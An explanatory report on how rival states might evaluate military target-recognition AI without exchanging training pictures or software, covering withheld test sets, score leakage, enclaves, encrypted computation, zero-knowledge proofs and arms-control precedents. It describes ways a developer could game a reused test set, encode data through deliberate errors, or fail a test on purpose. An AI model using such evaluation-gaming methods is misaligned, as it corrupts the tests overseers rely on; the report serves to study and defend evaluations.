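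A platform can guard against this by inspecting the code, supplying its own training program, or rounding the model's numbers before releasing it. A Ukrainian defence official told UNITED24 Media that developers cannot extract the data. The site reports that major firms audit the platform's security every year, but doesn't explain how the platform checks outgoing models.

Even if the platform were perfectly secure, models trained on it would transfer the capability to Ukraine's partners, as Ukraine intends. The platform's pictures mostly show Russian equipment, so a British model trained on them is no threat to Ukrainian tanks. According to Slovo i Dilo, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington warned that the data may be less useful in wars fought with other equipment.

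A is in the opposite position because its pictures show its own launchers. If B trained on A's platform, B's analysts would never see the pictures, but its missiles would carry software trained on them. Remote training makes sense for A only if it would otherwise be willing to send B the files but fears that B might pass them on or that the backgrounds might reveal where its launchers operate.

### Tests that return only scores

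The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, has used withheld pictures to test face-recognition software for more than two decades. Developers send a compiled program, which NIST can run without seeing the source code. NIST runs the program on its own computers, using visa photographs, police photographs and other pictures that the developers never see. It then publishes how often the program fails to match two pictures of the same person and how often it matches pictures of different people. A developer can submit a new version only every few months.

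Chinese companies, including SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu, Hikvision and Dahua, have submitted programs to NIST for testing. In October 2019 the US government put all five on a trade blacklist over their alleged role in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. NIST still published results for Chinese software that December, and SenseTime kept taking part in later tests. The United States has therefore used sensitive pictures to test software from companies it distrusts, without giving those companies the pictures.

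The precedent is weaker for weapons. Face-recognition companies take part because a good result helps them sell their products, but B's army has no such reason to hand its targeting software to a foreign laboratory.

NIST's reports can help developers improve their software. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 programs on 18 million pictures of 8 million people. Many programs were 10 to 100 times as likely to confuse two Asian or two African American people as two white people. Several programs from Asian developers didn't show this difference for Asian faces, and NIST suggested that their training data might be the reason. A developer who reads this knows which pictures to collect next, even though NIST has released none of its own.

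NIST's tests don't show how much scores alone improve software. In an earlier report, from 2018, NIST found that the best programs failed to find the right person in 0.2 percent of searches, down from 4 percent in 2014. It attributed most of this improvement to developers' switch to deep convolutional networks. Developers would have switched without NIST, though its rankings may have sped up the change.

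Medical researchers use a similar arrangement. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), which receives US government funding, began collecting chest scans and other images during the Covid-19 pandemic. It makes about 80 percent of them available for anyone to train on and withholds the other 20 percent for testing. A sampling program assigns each patient to one of the two sets and keeps the sets similar in age, sex, race and other respects. Developers submit a finished program, and MIDRC reports how well it performs on the withheld images. In MIDRC's competitions, teams have packaged their programs for the organisers to run, with a limited number of attempts.

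MIDRC's developers can train on the open 80 percent, which is much like the withheld part, so they can respond to a bad score by working harder on data they already have. If B's software fails for lack of launcher pictures, B has no such collection to train on, and a score would only confirm the failure.

Armed forces also give suppliers help beyond scores. In a notice for its Defence AI Model Arena, the UK Ministry of Defence says it will choose suppliers of object-recognition software for drones by how well their models perform. It then wants to work with the suppliers to improve the models, using representative data and feedback from live exercises, whereas a rival would get the scores at most.

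### How much information a score contains

Accuracy on n pictures can take n + 1 values, because a program can get anything from 0 to n of them right. A single accuracy figure therefore contains at most

log₂(n + 1) bits

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A score on 2,000 pictures can give B at most about 11 bits, and usually gives it less. If B already knows that its software is right about 90 percent of the time, most of the possible scores are very unlikely, and the actual score gives it about 6 bits.

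More detailed results can contain more information. If A divides the test into ten categories of 200 pictures and reports a score for each, the limit rises to about 77 bits. If A reports which pictures the program got right, the limit is 2,000 bits.

None of this is enough to copy the pictures. B could write a program that makes deliberate mistakes, so the number of mistakes encodes part of an image. But one radar image of 128 by 128 pixels contains about 131,000 bits before compression. At 11 bits a run, copying it would take about 12,000 runs, or more than 30 years at one run a day. A could make this even harder by restarting the program for every picture, so it can't coordinate its answers. By comparison, the 25-million-number network in the smuggling example contains 800 million bits.

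The number of bits doesn't measure how useful a result is. The message "Your software fails on buses with snow on the roof" could take fewer than 11 bits to send if A and B had agreed beforehand on a list of possible faults, and it might save B months of work. A score can also help B without improving its software. If B learned that it could find 97 percent of A's launchers, it might feel more confident about attacking them.

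### False progress on a reused test

A developer who tests many versions of a model on the same pictures will eventually find one that scores well partly by luck. This is also overfitting, but the developer overfits to the test set using only its scores, without seeing the pictures.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme case, which could happen to A with a test of 1,000 buses and 1,000 launchers. B submits 1,000 programs that each give every picture an arbitrary but fixed answer. Each program should be right about half the time, but by chance roughly 500 score slightly above 50 percent. B combines those 500 by majority vote. The combined program will score about 65 percent on A's test but 50 percent on new pictures, because it has learned nothing about buses or launchers.

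#### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a defence in *The reusable holdout*. The developer has a training set, and a tester holds a separate set of the same kind of data, called the holdout. For each question the developer asks, the method works like this:

1. The tester computes the score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two are close, the tester reports the training score. The developer learns only that the holdout agrees.
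3. If they differ by more than a threshold, the tester reports the holdout score with a little random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. Noise also blurs the threshold.
4. When the budget is used up, the tester stops answering.

A test of the reusable holdout used artificial data with 10,000 examples in each set and 10,000 variables, none related to the labels. When an analyst chose variables by checking them against an ordinary holdout, the resulting classifier appeared to be 63 percent accurate. Its true accuracy was 50 percent, and the reusable holdout gave roughly that figure.

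The method can answer a great many questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting. Gossmann, Pezeshk and colleagues (2021), most of them at the US Food and Drug Administration, adapted it to an accuracy measure common in medical imaging, for use with software that its makers keep updating.

It would suit A and B less well, because it assumes that the training set and the holdout are alike. If B has no good launcher pictures, its scores on its own data will differ from its scores on A's test for a legitimate reason. Almost every question would then use up part of the budget.

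#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own defence, the Ladder, doesn't need the training set. The tester shows only the best score so far, and changes it only when a new program beats it by more than a fixed step. Suppose the step is one percentage point and the best score is 90. The tester still shows 90 if the next program scores 90.6, but shows 92 if it scores 91.7, because the tester also rounds the new score to the nearest step.

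This stops the random-guess attack, because B can no longer see which of its programs scored slightly above half. Blum and Hardt prove that after k submissions on n pictures, the displayed best score is wrong by at most a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, so B could submit many more programs without making the limit much worse. But the guarantee is weak for a small test. With 1,000 submissions and 2,000 pictures, the expression comes to about 0.19, or 19 percentage points, which is more than the random-guess attack gains. The Ladder may do much better in practice, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

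Developers who aren't trying to cheat seem to overfit less than one might fear. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where teams submit many times against one test set and the organisers rank them at the end on another. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting. But B might have a reason to inflate its score, for instance if A had agreed to accept B's interceptors near its border once they passed the test.

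### Real progress by choosing the best version

Scores can also lead to a real improvement. Suppose B has built 20 versions of its software, and their true accuracy on pictures like A's averages 90 percent with a standard deviation of 2 points. B submits all 20 to A's test of 2,000 pictures and keeps the one with the highest score.

The best of 20 random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the test were perfect, B would gain 1.87 × 2, or about 3.7 points. But a test of 2,000 pictures has a random error of its own, with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 2,000), or about 0.67 points. The average gain is then

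1.87 × 2² / √(2² + 0.67²) ≈ 3.5 points

The winner's score will average about 93.9 percent, and its true accuracy about 93.5 percent. The 0.4-point difference is due to luck and will disappear on new pictures. The remaining 3.5 points are a real improvement that B will keep in a war.

B needs only 4.3 bits of information to get this improvement, because that is enough to name one of 20 versions. A limit on the number of bits that leave A's computers therefore protects the pictures but does little to restrict the capability B gains.

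The marginal gain is smaller, because B could have used its own test data to choose a version. If scores on B's own test correlated at 0.5 with accuracy on A's pictures, B could gain 1.9 points without A's help, and A's scores would add about 1.7 more. If B already had good pictures of A's launchers, A's scores would add almost nothing.

B could repeat the process with 20 variations of the winner, though they would probably resemble one another more than the original 20 did. If their standard deviation were 1 point, the second round would add about 1.6 points. Eventually B would run out of ideas or reach the limit of what its training data can support. Selection can only find the best version that B can build, so it can't replace launcher pictures that B doesn't have.

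The reusable holdout and the Ladder do little to protect A from this, because both are designed to keep scores accurate, and accurate scores help B choose. A Ladder with a step of one point would still show B roughly which of its 20 versions was best.

### What the remedies cost

A could allow fewer attempts, give less precise results or use new pictures for each test. The table shows these remedies in the example with 20 versions, assuming that B chooses at random when several versions tie or when none passes.

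| What A allows | B's average real gain | What B loses when it tries to fix a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 20 attempts, exact scores | 3.5 points | Nothing |
| 20 attempts, scores rounded to the nearest percent | 3.5 points | Very little |
| 20 attempts, scores rounded to the nearest 5 percent | 2.9 points | It can't see small repairs |
| 20 attempts, pass or fail at 93 percent | 2.8 points | It can't see how close it came |
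| 20 attempts, pass or fail at 90 percent | 1.5 points | The same, and it can't tell a good version from an adequate one |
| 3 attempts, exact scores | 1.6 points | It has few chances to check a repair |
| 20 attempts, exact scores, new pictures each time | 3.5 points | Comparisons between versions become less reliable |

Rounding the scores does little to protect A. Even when they are rounded to the nearest 5 percent, B keeps more than four fifths of its gain, because the best versions are the most likely to be rounded up to 95.

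Rounding can also hide the fix that A wants. Suppose B cuts the share of buses it wrongly flags from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. On a test with 1,000 buses and 1,000 launchers, that is 9 fewer mistakes in 2,000 answers, or 0.45 points, which is less than the test's random error. A separate score for buses would show the change clearly, as a fall from about 10 mistakes to 1. But if that score were rounded to the nearest 5 percent, the error rate would be zero both times.

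Reporting only pass or fail gives B the least information per attempt, but a pass still helps B choose a version if A sets the pass mark high, because any version that passes is probably among the best. A lower mark reveals less about which version is best, but A may then approve software that still endangers buses.

Using new pictures in each round removes the false part of B's progress from the scores and leaves the real part. It is also the most work for A, which has to photograph and label another set every time. B's scores become harder to compare, because scores from different sets differ by chance. With 2,000 pictures in each set, the difference between two scores has a random error of almost a full point.

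Limiting the number of attempts is the best of these remedies for both sides if B can fix the fault with its own pictures. B needs one attempt to find the fault and another to check the repair, which leaves it few chances to select a model version by its test score. A can therefore give B detailed results both times, including a separate score for buses.

A limit works only if A can enforce it. The organisers of the ImageNet competition allowed two submissions a week to their test server. In 2015 they announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, and they barred the team from the competition for a year. A could enforce a limit more easily than a public website, because it would be dealing with a single government and could count every program from that country's companies or laboratories against the same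 limit.

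## Tests in which both sides keep their secrets

With a withheld test set, A keeps its pictures at home, but B has to send A its targeting software. B is likely to refuse, because A could study the software to find ways to fool it and learn which of A's launchers it can recognise. There are four main ideas for running the test without either side seeing the other's secret.

| Method | Where A's pictures and B's software go | What both sides have to trust |
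|---|---|---|
| Neutral laboratory | To a third party, which runs the test | The third party's honesty and security |
| Sealed hardware | In encrypted form, to a computer that nobody can look inside while it runs | The makers of the chips and the software running on them |
| Encrypted joint computation | Nowhere, but the two sides exchange scrambled numbers | The mathematics and the programs that carry it out |
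| Zero-knowledge proof | To whichever side runs the test, so one secret has to move | The mathematics |

All four produce a score or a pass mark. Repeated scores would still help B choose its best version, just as they would if A ran the test itself.

### A neutral laboratory

A and B would agree on a laboratory, a metric and a number of attempts. A would give the laboratory its labelled pictures, and B would give it a finished program. The laboratory would run the program on computers with no outside connection, report the score to both governments and erase everything.

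Arms control offers a partial precedent. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, notes that the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear proliferation provide for verification by third parties. But inspectors under those treaties check factories and materials, and states don't normally give them working weapons software.

The computing would cost no more than an ordinary test, and the method works for models of any size. Most of the expense would go on security, because the laboratory would hold both secrets and both countries' intelligence services would want to get in. There doesn't seem to be a published design or trial of such a laboratory for military AI, so its cost is unknown.

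### Sealed hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer. The processor encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a key that it creates at the start and destroys at the end. Even the computer's owner should be unable to read the data.

A and B also need to know which program is running inside the enclave. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs the hash with this key. A and B compare this hash with that of the program they agreed on, and send their secrets only if the two match.

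Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a model's owner and a tester can use an enclave:

1. One side rents the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power.
2. Both sides check the signed fingerprint.
3. Each side can upload a dummy version of its model or test, so that the other can write compatible code.
4. Each side uploads its real material. It can black out secret parts of its code if a checking program confirms that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
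5. Both sides approve the code. The enclave runs it and sends the result to one or both of them.

In an early trial, the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and the company Anthropic tested GPT-2, a small public language model, on public biology questions. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the evaluation took less than two hours once the material was in place.

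Trask and colleagues also tested a private Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on private prompts. Some prompts came from AILuminate, a safety test that no model had seen in that form, and others from Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The team believes this was the first time an enclave had protected both one organisation's advanced model and another's closed test. The model ran on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The recognition network in the earlier smuggling example needs only 0.1 gigabytes, so size would not be a problem for B.

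Trust would be a bigger problem. Google owned the model and the computers, and its services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Some of its code was proprietary, so the testers could not inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which ran the AILuminate test, knew and accepted this. If B were in Google's position, A would send launcher pictures to B's computers and rely partly on B to confirm that the computers were sealed.

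#### What it costs

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5 percent, but they take that figure from a 2023 article by the chip maker Nvidia. They found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues measured the cost of an enclave without a graphics processor. They ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three tests.

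| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on four processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Four processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics processor, no enclave, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and the lack of a graphics processor accounts for most of the rest of the increase. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with a suitable graphics processor to cost perhaps five times as much as an ordinary test. Either government could easily afford that for a few thousand pictures.

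#### Trusting the chip

Companies can usually accept an enclave because the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to conspire against them. A rival government has more reason to worry. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so if A were the United States, B might suspect that A could order them to help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. Researchers have already found several ways to attack enclaves.

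Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from different makers, so that each side could rely on the result from a chip it trusts. But both sides' secrets would have to be loaded onto every chip, and one faulty or rigged chip would be enough to leak them.

### Encrypted joint computation

A and B could also calculate the score together without putting their secrets in one place. Each side splits its secret numbers into random-looking pieces and gives some of the pieces to the other.

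Suppose A's secret is 42 and B's is 30, and they want to learn only the sum. They agree to keep just the last two digits of any result.

1. A splits 42 into 17 and 25, keeps 17 and sends 25 to B.
2. B splits 30 into 45 and 85, which add up to 130 and so count as 30. B keeps 45 and sends 85 to A.
3. A adds 17 and 85 and gets 102, which counts as 2. B adds 25 and 45 and gets 70.
4. They reveal these two results and add them, which gives 72.

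The pieces each side received were random, so they revealed nothing by themselves. In this tiny example, A can still learn B's number by subtracting 42 from 72. A score on 2,000 pictures reveals far less about either side's secret.

A neural network also has to multiply and compare numbers, which requires the computers to exchange many more messages. In *PUMA*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023) reported that LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion adjustable numbers, took about five minutes to produce one token this way. Later systems may be faster, and B's recognition network would probably be much smaller.

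*PUMA* also uses three computers, and any two of them could combine their pieces to recover the secrets. A and B would therefore need a third party that would not conspire with either, though this party would see much less than a neutral laboratory would. Other methods need only two computers but usually take longer, especially if they also have to stop a participant from breaking the rules.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

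A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) gives the three standard requirements: an honest prover can convince the verifier, a dishonest one almost never can, and the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

B could use such a proof to show how its software scored:

1. B gives A a commitment to its network, a kind of sealed fingerprint that prevents B from substituting another network later.
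2. B writes out the network's calculations as a long series of simple arithmetic steps.
3. B runs the network on the test pictures and produces a proof that the committed network earned the stated score.
4. A checks the proof without seeing the network.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* for a range of models with private weights. But the test data were public, and B would need A's pictures to run its network on them. If B instead sent its software to A, A could prove that it had calculated the score honestly on secret pictures, but A would then have the software. To protect both secrets, A and B would have to produce the proof through encrypted joint computation, which would require more computation.

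Proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. Schnabl and colleagues describe the method as orders of magnitude slower than an enclave. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proofs for language models with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes each. At 15 minutes per proof, proving 2,000 answers would take about three weeks, though B's smaller network should need much less time.

The method suits a test that uses only pictures of buses, since A has little reason to hide them. B would first commit to its network, A would then release new bus pictures, and B would prove how many the network had wrongly flagged. B couldn't train the committed network on the pictures, and A would never see the network. B could still use the pictures to train its next version.

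### How to check a warhead without seeing it

The most developed answer to a similar problem comes from nuclear disarmament. If two states agree to dismantle warheads, an inspector has to confirm that a closed container holds a real warhead without learning how the warhead is built.

One approach uses a template, a reference measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Inspectors compare each of the other objects with this template. Because the measurement could reveal the warhead's design, the equipment needs an information barrier, an automatic system that makes the comparison internally and shows only "valid" or "invalid".

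The owner of the warhead fears that the barrier secretly records the measurement, and the inspector fears that the owner has rigged it to show "valid" every time. An enclave raises much the same fears.

#### The 2014 scheme

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a method that never records the sensitive image. It sends neutrons through the object towards detectors filled with tiny droplets. Dense parts of the object let fewer neutrons through, and some of those that reach the detectors turn a droplet into a visible bubble.

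Before the inspection, the owner secretly puts bubbles in each detector to form the negative of a genuine warhead's image. Suppose both sides have agreed on a total of 1,200 bubbles in each detector. The owner puts 700 in a detector where a genuine warhead would produce 500, and 300 in one where it would produce 900. After exposure to a genuine warhead, both contain about 1,200, with random variation of about 35. The inspector sees the same total everywhere and learns nothing about the warhead's shape.

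An owner who wanted to pass off a fake could prepare a negative that matches it. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which prepared set of detectors goes with the reference warhead and which goes with the object under test. With one reference warhead and one test object, each round gives the inspector an even chance of catching a cheat. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 95 percent after five rounds.

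#### The experiment

The 2014 results came from calculations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then built a simple version at Princeton, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They arranged two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a hood in place of a warhead and placed seven detectors behind it.

The researchers measured each arrangement ten times and added up the bubble counts. They then calculated the probability that a genuine match would differ from the flat pattern by at least as much as the measured result did.

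| Object under test | Probability of such a difference in a genuine match |
|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 47 percent |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | Less than 1 in 10 million billion |
| One steel cube added | Less than 1 in 10 million billion |
| One steel cube removed | About 3 in 10 million billion |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3 percent |

The method easily detected a reversed pattern and a missing or extra cube. The change from steel to aluminium was harder to detect, and Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences of that size. They used only one viewing direction and one neutron energy, and no nuclear material.

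They also worked out how often a cheat would succeed when there are several objects. Let n be the number of objects, including the reference, and let β be the chance that a mismatched object passes by accident. If all the objects except the reference are fakes, the owner escapes detection with a probability of at most

1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

With ten objects and β at 10 percent, that is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 19 percent. Repeating the test lowers it.

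#### Objections

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues reviewed the scheme at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, they point out that it shows only that objects are alike. If the reference is an empty container, other empty containers will pass. Inspectors therefore need a reference warhead they know is genuine, perhaps one they picked from a deployed missile, and must keep track of it between inspections.

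The reviewers also warn that a failed test can reveal secrets. If the neutron source doesn't run, the inspector sees the owner's negative and can work out the image of the warhead. A slightly misplaced object reveals some of its edges, and small errors can add up over many inspections.

### Why software is harder to test

A warhead inspection checks whether two objects match, while A's test has to measure how B's software behaves in thousands of situations. No reference program exists that always gives the right answer, so A cannot check the software by comparing it with one. Comparing two copies of B's software would not reveal their shared errors, since they would match even if both misidentified buses as launchers.

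Failure also has a different role. An honest owner expects every warhead to pass, so the inspector should normally see only a flat pattern. A's test is useful because B's software may fail. B needs to know something about the failures to fix them, so the test has to reveal more than whether the software passed.

Inspectors also have less to measure in AI than they did in missiles. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used neutron detectors to tell missile types apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable physical measurement that trained experts can check against an objective standard to detect harmful behaviour in advance.

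But a match between objects could be useful for checking that B fields the software it submitted.

### Misleading tests and substituted software

B may suspect that A has chosen misleading pictures. A could mislabel some, choose unusually hard ones to make B's software look more dangerous than it is, or choose easy ones to make B overconfident. The better a method hides the pictures, the harder it is for B to notice these tricks.

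The random choice in the warhead scheme suggests a partial remedy. A could seal ten batches of bus pictures and give B a fingerprint of each, so that neither side could change them unnoticed. B would open nine at random and check the labels, and the test would use the tenth. If A had tampered with one batch, that batch would have only a one in ten chance of being the one tested. B could train on the nine open batches, so A would be unlikely to accept this method for pictures of launchers.

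A may suspect that B doesn't field the software it submitted. B could pass the test with a cautious program, then load a more aggressive one into its interceptors. Schnabl and colleagues' system ties each score to a fingerprint of the model. They suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use this after an accident to prove that the car's software had passed an audit.

For weapons, A's inspectors would have to pick interceptors at random from B's bases and check the fingerprint of the software inside. The checking device would need its own information barrier, and B could load different software the next day.

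B might also fail on purpose to hide how well its software recognises A's launchers. Marleau and colleagues raise a similar possibility for warheads, and recall that Saddam Hussein said he wanted his neighbours to believe he had nuclear weapons.

### Missile telemetry

Rivals have exchanged real test data before. The START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to give each other recordings of telemetry, the measurements of its own performance that a missile transmits during a test flight.

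The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* sets out the rules. Within 50 days of a test flight, each side had to provide:

- tapes of all the telemetry that the missile had broadcast
- a description of the data format, except for data broadcast from a re-entry vehicle, the part that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere
- the missile's acceleration during each stage of the flight
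- the times at which re-entry vehicles separated

The other side could use these data to estimate how much weight the missile could carry and how many warheads it could release. The treaty allowed encryption only in a few cases, such as for some data from the front section after it separated. Each side also had to let the other acquire machines to play the tapes. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Cold War Telemetry Processing Unit* describes equipment that Russia supplied and the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, used on Russian tapes. Neither side could publish the other's data without permission.

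New START, which took effect in 2011, required much less. It allowed telemetry exchanges on up to five launches a year, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*. Each year from 2012 to 2019, the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission settled on one launch by each side. The telemetry annex, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, excluded all data from re-entry vehicles and let each side encrypt telemetry from any launch it didn't intend to share.

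Each side chose which of its launches to share, which caused suspicion. The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, predicted that Russia would share data from ageing missiles and withhold data from new ones. B could similarly submit old software.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, according to Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026), and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, Blinova (2026) reports for the same Russian state outlet that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but the statement did not restore the exchange.

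Telemetry is a better precedent for sharing test results than for sharing training data, because it described the sender's own missile. It was also easier to check than software test results are. A missile broadcasts over a wide area, so the other side could record some of the signal and compare it with the tape the sender provided. When one side tests software on its own computers, the other can't record the results independently.

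### The RAMOS satellites

The Russian-American Observation Satellites project, or RAMOS, comes closer to sharing training data. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a rocket launch and have to distinguish it from sunlit clouds and other natural sources. In 1983 a Soviet system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles.

The United States and Russia started RAMOS in 1992. Drew Ex Machina's *RAMOS the Russian American Observation Satellites* (2014) says the program was meant to supply data for both countries' next early-warning satellites and to encourage cooperation between their armed forces. Two Russian-built satellites carrying instruments from both countries were to fly together and photograph clouds in three dimensions, in wavelengths from infrared to ultraviolet.

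The partners also made joint observations before building the satellites. *RAMOS near term observations* describes two occasions when an American research aircraft and a Russian spacecraft collected data at the same time. The long-term aim was a database of natural background radiation. FlightGlobal reported that sensors from both countries also flew on one American aircraft.

Like A's bus pictures, these background measurements show what a system should ignore, and neither side has to reveal its missiles. They could prevent a false alarm that might start a nuclear war, but they could also help each side detect the other's real launches. Both governments could regard that as an advantage, since a state that trusts its warning system has less reason to fire in haste, whereas A gains no similar benefit from improvements to B's targeting software.

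Aviation Week's *RAMOS satellite launch delayed, DOD says* attributed a one-year delay to cuts by Congress and slow talks on an agreement between the governments. The US Missile Defense Agency cancelled the project in 2004, before any satellites had flown, and said it would look for another joint programme. A year later SpaceNews reported that the agency had not found one. RAMOS therefore shows that two former enemies could agree to collect such data together, but it does not show that either would have gained much from the data.

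### Proposals for military AI

A search for a scheme designed specifically to test military AI between rival states found none, although one may exist outside the public literature.

The nearest proposals have other purposes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* covers rival states but focuses on general-purpose AI, and mentions autonomous weapons only as another possible subject for an agreement. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) draws on nuclear inspections to consider how states could verify rules on AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips. Baker concludes that the difficulties could be manageable, but only if governments first develop secure and affordable ways to inspect the hardware without exposing other secrets.

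The enclave trials protected both a model and a test, but the participants were companies, non-profits and the safety institutes of friendly governments. They wanted the test to succeed, and they could fall back on contracts and courts if someone cheated. A and B would have neither advantage. They could start with a test that would do little harm if it leaked, such as one using pictures of buses and an old version of B's software.
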